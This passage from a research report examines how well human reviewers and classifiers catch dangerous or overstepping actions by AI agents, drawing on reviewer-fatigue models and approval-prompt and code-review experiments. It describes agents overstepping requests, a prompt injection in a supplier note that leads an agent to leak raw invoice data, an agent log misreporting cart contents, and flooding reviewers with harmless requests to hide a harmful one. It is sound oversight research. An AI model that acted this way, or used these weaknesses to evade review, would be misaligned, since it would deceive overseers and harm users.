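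Attempts to remove the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised detection. It alternated short bursts of frequent targets with feedback and longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms, as expected if it lowered the threshold. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

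### What prevalence means for planted tests

The prevalence effect can bias planted tests, because each planted action makes harm more common. If one ordinary action in 1,000 is harmful and testers plant one harmful action in every 20, reviewers see harmful actions about 50 times as often as usual. This may make them more suspicious, in which case the test would overstate their ordinary catch rate.

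Keeping planted harmful actions rare makes the test slow. If one action in 1,000 is planted, a reviewer must make 20,000 decisions to see 20 of them. At 16.3 seconds per decision, the median Hossain and colleagues measured for a bare approval prompt, this takes about 90 hours. The result would still be imprecise, since a reviewer who catches 17 of the 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 64% to 95%. Splitting the decisions among a team saves time but measures only the team's average catch rate.

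Perfect scores also need a correction, because a reviewer who catches all 20 planted actions would have an infinite d′. Caruso and colleagues replaced a perfect rate from N trials with 1 − 1/(2N), which is 97.5% for 20 trials.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In visual search, detection varies with what reviewers see, whereas Turan's simulation makes it depend on how much they have already reviewed. Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. They included ordinary but ambiguous steps, such as installing a software package, as well as disguised attacks and harmless commands that look alarming.

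An automatic filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Simple rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. If the score reaches a chosen cut-off, the filter sends the action to a reviewer; otherwise the action runs. Turan assigned a cost to each outcome:

| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs automatically | Cost if the filter sends it to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
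| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and the weaker of two language models, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost every action to the reviewer. The filter could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the safe ones too. This result depends on the chosen penalty of 50, and a smaller penalty would favour sending fewer actions. The cost table also leaves out any effects on the reviewer.

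Turan therefore added a reliability curve. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the number that the reviewer can do before tiring, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches the minimum of 20% at the 65th. A dangerous action can get through if the filter lets it run or a tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried different cut-offs and counted the dangerous actions that got through either way, treating actions labelled "needs approval" and "should be blocked" as dangerous.

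| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Let through if the reviewer gets everything | Let through with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% | 52% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% | 37% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% | 14% |

The last column is our calculation from the same curve, not Turan's. It assumes a perfect filter that sends the reviewer all 83 dangerous actions and nothing else.

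Sending everything is worse because reviewing the 42 safe actions leaves the reviewer more tired when the dangerous ones arrive. But even with the perfect filter, 37% of the dangerous actions would still get through at C = 25, because 83 reviews are too many for this person. Two such reviewers who split the 83 actions equally would let through only about 7%.

The advantage of sending reviewers fewer actions also depends on the filter picking out dangerous ones better than chance. In the model, even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions they see. If the filter chose at random, each additional review would therefore increase the expected number of catches, and sending everything would be best. An organisation that cuts its escalation rate without testing its filter could easily end up catching fewer dangerous actions.

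The finding that too much review lets more dangerous actions through follows from a curve that Turan assumed. The curve has no false-alarm rate for the reviewer, so someone who refused everything would count as perfectly reliable. The labels are one author's judgements, and all the results come from the same 125 actions. About two-thirds of those actions are dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

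*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation raised the catch rate by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Turan's model implies that someone could overload a reviewer with harmless requests to make a harmful one easier to miss.

### Choosing cases for a limited expert

Turan took the main ideas from research on "learning to defer", in which AI systems decide some cases and leave others to a person. The simplest systems give the person any case where the AI's confidence is low, regardless of whether the person is likely to do better or has time to decide it.

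*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases when experts' time is limited. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about a case. Another estimates this for each human expert, and needs only one expert's decision on each past case to learn from. In training, both models give more weight to cases where an error is more serious. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any expert's quota.

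Assigning the batch together matters because the best expert for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about an easy case and a 90% chance on a hard one, while Ben's chances are 94% and 60%. Each has time for one case. If Ana gets the easy case because she is slightly better at it, Ben gets the hard one, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.84.

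Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4%. The analysts' errors depended on the case but not on how many cases they had already seen. DeCCaF can therefore keep to a quota but can't determine how large it should be.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for fatigue directly. It assigns each case to the AI or the expert based on the case itself and the number of cases the expert has already handled. The simulated expert warms up before tiring. In one example session of 100 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to nearly 100% after five decisions, and then declines towards 70%, falling below 85% after about 38 decisions.

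FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It is rewarded for each correct final decision and penalized for using the expert more or less than the agreed amount. Because sending a case now makes the expert less accurate later, it has to plan ahead. It might send a hard case to the expert early in the session but leave a similar one to the AI near the end.

On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that assumed constant human performance, even for simulated experts with patterns of fatigue that were not used in its training. However, it was not tested with real experts. The simulated experts were equally accurate on every image at a given level of fatigue, and every image tired them equally. Real reviewers find some cases harder than others, and a long log probably tires them more than a short command.

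Both methods also assume that every case needs an immediate answer. When the cases are an agent's actions, handing decisions to the AI while the reviewer is tired could remove human review from the cases that need it. If the work can wait, holding a risky action until a rested reviewer is available would often be safer.

### When competent reviewers disagree

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions are harmful. With bank fraud, it often becomes clear later whether a transaction was fraudulent, and Turan excludes such cases from the argument for this reason. Many agent actions never get such a clear answer. For example, whether an agent should install an unfamiliar package without asking depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to accept.

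Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged 156 scenarios in which an agent could act or hold back. One pair agreed on 78.2% of them. Given how often each chose "act", they would have agreed on about 50.7% by chance, so their κ was 0.56. The other two pairs had κ values of 0.47 and 0.60.

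Turan reports a Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two raters) of 0.52 for three reviewers of the 125 actions. A language model played all three: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their disagreement partly reflects their assigned roles, so it is weak evidence about how much human reviewers disagree.

Three annotators in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) agreed even less. They used the same written criteria to decide where to intervene in a sequence of 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and none was flagged by all three.

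Agreement improves when the question is narrower. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a κ of 0.82 among experts who had trained together before marking the harmful steps in agents' tasks. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), annotators received written policies and judged whether an action would break them, and an automated auditor agreed with the human majority at a κ of 0.88. It is evidently easier to agree on whether an action breaks a stated rule than on whether it is too risky, although a rule can only cover risks its author foresaw.

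Disagreement about which actions are safe limits the catch rate a reviewer can reach. Turan's cautious persona labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87. If the cautious labels are correct, 80 actions are dangerous, and the pragmatic reviewer, who objects to only 38, can catch at most 48% of them. If the pragmatic labels are correct, the cautious reviewer wrongly stops at least 48% of the safe actions. Either reviewer can score badly without being tired or careless. In signal detection theory, they may have the same sensitivity but different thresholds.

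One way to avoid this problem is to plant only actions that every competent reviewer would refuse. A miss then indicates a real failure, but the catch rate covers only obvious harm. Another is to have reviewers judge the same actions twice, once when rested and again weeks later in the middle of a busy shift. Differences in values can't explain why the same person approves a command they previously refused. This would measure reliability without settling who is right, though a reviewer who makes the same mistake both times would look perfectly reliable.

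For everything in between, the organisation has to decide whose judgement counts as correct and publish that choice with the catch rate. It must also decide what rate is good enough. Langer and colleagues note in their 2025 seminar report that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. A catch rate of 84% may be fine for commands that a developer can undo, but far too low for irrecoverable payments.

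## Experiments in which people review AI agents' actions and work

In 2026, several research teams planted faults in AI agents' actions and work to measure how often people catch them. In some experiments, people approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. In others, people checked work an agent had already finished.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest of these experiments is the one behind Claude Code's new default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. One approval prompt contained a dangerous command, but only as text, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared it with the classifier's response to the same command.

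The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). With so many testers, the sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other two cells:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
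|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, they would together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so adding the person raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The gain was smaller than expected from the two separate catch rates. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only 6, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, or perhaps less obviously dangerous. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore underestimate how much gets past both.

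The result also depends on whether a person can overrule the classifier. If people could, and answered as these testers did, they would stop only 137 commands, or 13%. A warning from the classifier would presumably make them more careful, but the testers saw no warnings, so the experiment can't show by how much.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

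Fatigue is the obvious explanation for this fall, but differences between testers could also account for some of it. Each tester met one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who approves everything at a glance gets through more prompts than someone who reads them, so careless testers may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts. Planting one command early and another late for the same tester would help to separate the two explanations, although the first command might put the tester on guard.

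### What the 13.6% can support

The testers had less at stake than developers protecting their own files, but people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity is uncertain, but this matters less for comparing them with the classifier. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. With a catch rate of 89%, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.9. To match that with a catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have had to refuse only about one in three million harmless commands. The classifier may have changed between the two tests, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

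A more serious problem is that Anthropic, which was promoting the classifier, compared it with people who were busy coding, not with people whose job was to read every command. The 2026 experiment therefore shows that the classifier far outperforms people who approve commands out of habit, but not how it compares with a careful reviewer. In the earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

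It also doesn't show how many reviewers are careful. If one tester in seven stops every dangerous command and the rest stop none, an organisation could find the careful people and give them the riskiest work. Planting two dangerous commands per tester would test this. Fewer than 2% of testers would catch both if everyone had the same chance of catching each one, compared with 13.6% if a careful minority made all the catches.

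### A simulated day with an assistant

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, in sessions of about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were oversteps, actions that went beyond the request, such as reading the user's private messages.

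Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Oversteps stopped | Mean time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model screens actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person writes standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

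Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 oversteps (40.3%) and refused about 6% of the necessary actions. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 0.7. The rough estimates for Anthropic's testers were 0.8 and 1.5, so Yan's participants were apparently better at telling good actions from bad and more willing to refuse.

The average covers very different oversteps. Participants approved a phone call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Leaving out the phone call raises the catch rate to 68%. Also, not every approval was clearly a mistake. A traveller may be glad of $12 travel insurance that they forgot to request, but Yan counts approving it as a failure because it was outside the task. By contrast, testers were very unlikely to want Anthropic's dangerous command to run.

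In the second design, the AI model ran eight actions that it judged to fit the request and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven oversteps, but participants still approved 46% of the oversteps. Better screening saved them eight decisions but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Why standing rules protected less

Participants in the third design set rules before the day began for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first or could never act. The share of oversteps stopped was 20 percentage points lower with these rules than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The difference from the AI-screened design was about 15 points, but it was not statistically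 reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 245 oversteps in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore explicitly approved nearly 90% of the oversteps that took effect.

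Choosing "ask first" was often reasonable, because a participant who chose "never" for all four kinds would have blocked six of the 11 necessary actions as well as all the oversteps. No necessary action required private information, so choosing "never" for that kind wouldn't have blocked any of them. Only 10 of the 35 participants did so, but participants couldn't have known what the assistant would need later.

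This group approved 67% of the oversteps they saw, while people who decided on every action approved 40%. That difference is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that "never" rules removed decisions that cautious people would have made correctly. This can't be the full explanation, because even with the automatic blocks included, 60% of this group's oversteps went through. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk and relaxed. Yan's design can't test this, because the groups differed in several ways at once.

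Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group near the end to bring its size closer to the others. But among the 94 people who remained from the initial random assignment, the rules did slightly worse still, stopping a share of oversteps 25 percentage points lower than approval of every action did.

Before the simulation, Yan had asked everyone how an assistant should handle similar cases. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts about oversteps they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or not connected the prompt with their earlier answer. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling did not indicate which design protected them.

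### Why one group caught 60% and the other 13.6%

Yan's participants stopped oversteps more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, even though the oversteps were milder and the participants were not software professionals. Session length explains little of the gap, because even testers who saw the command early caught it only about 17% of the time. Three other differences between the studies could matter more.

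One difference is prevalence. In Yan's simulation, seven of 18 actions (39%) were oversteps. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, which is less than 2% of the prompts for anyone who answered more than 50. In the visual-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the catch rate fell from 93% to 70% when targets became rare. An equal shift, measured in standard deviations on a bell curve, would reduce a catch rate of 60% to about 24%. If approving commands resembles searching images, prevalence could therefore account for most of the gap, but not all of it.

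Yan's groups show no sign of a prevalence effect. When people decided on everything, oversteps made up 39% of the prompts, and people caught 60% of those oversteps. With standing rules, oversteps made up 52% of the prompts and people caught 33% of them. With AI screening, the figures were 70% and 54%. However, the groups differed in other ways, and oversteps were common in all of them, whereas the effect is strongest when targets are very rare.

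The studies also differed in whether reviewing was the main task. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and gave them nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study, and each prompt interrupted their work, which gave them a reason to answer it quickly. Neither study varied whether reviewing was the main task, so the effect on approval prompts is a guess, though one that fits what the National Academies call the multitasking effect.

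The prompts also differed in how plainly they described the action. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" and could open a small window to see the technical name. A coding agent's prompt typically shows the command itself, so the reader has to work out what it would do. This takes effort even for an expert, and a reader who doesn't do it can't tell a dangerous command from a routine one.

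There is a little evidence that reviewers do better when an agent's actions are presented plainly. When Hossain and colleagues organised an agent's log around the consequences of its actions, people approved 24.2% of unsafe actions instead of 32.5%, although the difference could still be due to chance. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight arrangements. The arrangement had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected the ones they could see. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement.

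No experiment has yet varied these three factors separately for approval prompts. An experiment the size of Anthropic's, with 1,053 testers, could do so by planting either one dangerous command or several, telling testers either to code or to supervise, and showing either the raw command or a plain description. Distinguishing a catch rate of 14% from one of 24% takes about 240 people in each condition, and each of the three comparisons would have more than 500 in each.

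### Checking code that looks finished

Reviewing an agent's finished work is a different problem, because no prompt points to the step that went wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a silent fault that the study's automatic checks did not detect, and in two it visibly failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

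Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Their code had to pass the automatic checks before they could move on. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and that code could pass them and still be wrong.

The programmers fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%, but the rate varied widely with the fault. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people (75%) fixed it. In a task about merging overlapping class times, the code also merged classes that ran back to back, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only one person in 12 fixed that. The overall rate therefore depends as much on which six faults were planted as on the programmers.

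Most participants did check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each person did, and their counts show where the 43 unsuccessful reviews broke down:

| Where the review broke down | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not one that could expose the fault | 5 |
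| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task, mainly for lack of initiative. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code can't reveal a fault that the example doesn't touch, though it feels like reviewing. To expose the billing fault, a reviewer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. In another task, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried it, and found that the program failed.

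Attention to detail mattered later, in five reviews where the participant looked at output that showed the fault and didn't notice the problem. Expertise probably affected every stage, since a programmer who doesn't know how such code usually goes wrong won't know what to test.

The same counts fit the formula from Manheim and Homewood. Participants did some checking in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), found the fault in 32 of those 65 (49%) and fixed it in 28 of those 32 (88%). Multiplying the three rates gives the overall 39%. Checking in every task would have raised this to only about 43%, while finding the fault every time they checked would have raised it to 80%. A rule that every developer must review the agent's code before accepting it would have achieved little here, because they already did some checking in nearly every task.

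### Confidence, effort and experience

After 79% of the unsuccessful reviews, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the fault or missed it, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were poor for comparing different people, since one person's 4 might be another's 3. A company could use such ratings to notice that a reviewer was less careful than usual, but not to rank its reviewers.

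Time was a better sign of a successful review. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the fault, so the figures exaggerate how much longer careful checking takes. Successful reviewers also spent 62% of the task without typing, when they may have been reading or thinking, compared with 43% for unsuccessful ones. Keystrokes per minute, cursor movement and heart rate did not distinguish the two groups. Employers would therefore learn little about the quality of reviews from how busy the reviewers looked.

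Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger group. People who often delegated work to agents were no better at catching the agent's faults than people who seldom did, which suggests that using agents doesn't train people to supervise them.

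In a larger experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge ten assertions each. Assertions are statements in code of conditions that a program's result must satisfy. AI models had written these, and about half were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident in their judgments of both. Neither general programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do well.

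Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. An assertion is one line, and the participant knows exactly what to judge. Checking a whole program also requires deciding what to test, and experience may help more with that. Another possible explanation is chance, since the effect in the smaller study only just reached statistical significance.

Kaufman and Murali also measured false alarms. Participants rejected 26% of the correct assertions. Combined with their catch rate of 49%, this gives a sensitivity of only 0.6. They took an average of 123 seconds to identify an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. The incorrect assertion they missed most often was about a function that lists the elements two lists share. It looked plausible but failed when one list contained a duplicate, and only 10% of those who saw it noticed the error.

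The rarity of faults can't explain these misses, because half of the assertions were wrong. People did little better in a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a technology company used a web agent's ordinary log to check its answers, half of which were wrong. The reported averages imply that the participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones.

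In an earlier part of that research, another 12 people used the agent themselves. One of them ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log recorded three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The participant had read the log carefully enough, but the log came from the agent and was wrong.

### What makes reviewers look again

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a silent fault came straight after one with a visible failure, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a task with no fault came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group contained six people, and the tasks were not equally hard, so this is only weak evidence. It matches what people said in interviews before the experiment. One described checking an agent's work at first and then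 stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

If the hint is right, an obvious planted fault would make the reviewer more alert for the next item or two, until a run of good work undid the effect. Planting faults close together would therefore overstate the catch rate in ordinary work, even if there were few planted faults overall.

Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped participants more. After three tasks, the experimenters showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check the code, which over 90% did in both rounds. But the share of reviews that produced evidence of the fault rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which the participant recognised it from 31% to 54%.

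Practice could explain some of this improvement, because all participants did the rounds in the same order and received the feedback. Several also said they had begun to suspect a trap. Whatever the cause, participants' confidence hardly changed, even though they had just learned that they had missed faults.

### The measured decline and the simulated one

Turan's simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action at first and still stops 20% when exhausted. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% near the start of a session, which is worse than the simulated reviewer's exhausted rate. Turan acknowledges that the model is optimistic about fresh reviewers and that a larger share of dangerous actions would get through in practice.

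The simulated reviewer's relative decline is more realistic. The testers' catch rate after 50 prompts was about 30% of its early value. If the simulated reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews, its reliability falls to 50% of its initial value by the 50th review and 20% by the 65th. Multiplying the curve by 0.17 gives catch rates of 8.5% and 3.4% at those points, and the measured 5% lies between them.

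This agreement only weakly supports the curve, because many other curves would fit just as well. A reviewer might get steadily worse from the first prompt, or stay at 17% for 40 prompts and then suddenly give up. Telling these apart would require the catch rate at every stage of the session, and Anthropic's article gives it only for the start and end.

In the simulation, sending Turan's reviewer 64% of the actions instead of all of them raised the share of dangerous actions stopped from 43% to 58%. Multiplying the curve by 0.17 to reflect the lower starting point makes every catch less likely in the same proportion. Sending 64% is then still best, but it raises the share stopped only from about 7% to 10%. Getting reviewers like Anthropic's testers to read the commands would help much more than sending them fewer actions to review.

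People don't always get worse as they go on. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved in the second round, after feedback on the first. Anthropic's testers, who got worse, saw nothing go wrong when they approved the dangerous command, because only its text was false. Feedback might have slowed their decline, but neither experiment tested this.

Scrutiny also seems to decline over longer periods of ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people who each reviewed repeatedly. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Their approval of human programmers' code fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient towards everyone. But some of the extra approvals may have been deserved, and because nobody planted faults in the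 code, the records can't show how many faults the reviewers let through.

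## Experiments on giving reviewers better evidence and AI help

Many of the people who missed faults in these experiments never saw the evidence that would have revealed those faults. Designers can show reviewers more of what an agent did, arrange the same facts so that the important ones stand out, or have an AI system judge the work first. The first two options leave the whole judgement to the reviewer, while the third has the AI do part of it but requires the reviewer to decide whether to believe the AI's verdict.

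### More facts and better arrangement

An approval prompt shows one action, but the reason to refuse it may be found several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

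Their experiment divided 80 volunteers equally among four interfaces. The plain prompt briefly described the action. A second version added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The full log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order. The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but combined them to state the action's consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the events behind it and left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the user's rule.

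Each volunteer judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 seconds |

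The values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (the threshold for refusing) come from counts pooled across people, so they hide individual differences. They suggest that better evidence helped people tell unsafe actions from safe ones but also made them more willing to refuse. People caught 76% of the unsafe actions with the ledger and 45% with the plain prompt. With the ledger's sensitivity but the plain prompt's threshold, they would have caught about 55%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the lower threshold.

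That part of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work. Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, and people usually raise their threshold for flagging something when targets are rare.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the share of unsafe actions people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may be no effect. The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either interface.

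Better evidence also takes time to read. Consider again the company whose agents propose 1,000 actions an hour, and suppose that 20 of them are harmful. If the experiment's catch rates and median times held, and any action that nobody had time to review went ahead, the reviewers would stop the following numbers of harmful actions:

| Interface | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 9 | 9 |
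| Full log | 6 | 13 |
| Ledger | 8 | 15 |

With five reviewers, the company would do best to keep the plain prompt, because the team could at least look at everything, and better evidence helps only when reviewers have time to use it.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several ways of presenting a web agent's work to people who had to decide whether its answer was correct. In a preliminary study, 12 people used three displays. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short summary that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

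The final study used an improved checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant parts of the log. A list below the requirements showed the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family visiting an aquarium did not live locally. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log.

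| | Ordinary log | Checklist display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Mean time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the checklist because people rejected none of the correct answers. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same number as with the ordinary log.

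With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in false confidence barely reaches statistical significance. The checklists may explain that rise, because the experimenters wrote them by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, so some of the agent's errors looked like verified facts.

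The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this problem by taking its facts from a monitor that records the agent's actions, without using the agent's description of them. The reviewer must then trust the monitor. The volunteers had seen only correct statements, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations. If reviewers catch 76% of violations when the monitor detects them and 45%, as with a plain prompt, when it doesn't, their overall catch rate would be about 72%. If incomplete statements reassured them so much that they approved everything the monitor missed, the rate would be 68%.

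Nobody has yet measured how reviewers respond to a faulty ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether they notice.

### Evidence that settles the question

An agent's log often already contains the information needed to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation, so these percentages are approximate. They still suggest that a separate reviewer could often find evidence of an error if it stood out from the rest of the log.

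In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence a weaker AI reviewer needs to judge a stronger coding agent. Six AI models reviewed code changes by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The most common fault in these changes was an omission. In one case, the agent had to make a program reject any value other than True or False. It added a sensible-looking check, but the program still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

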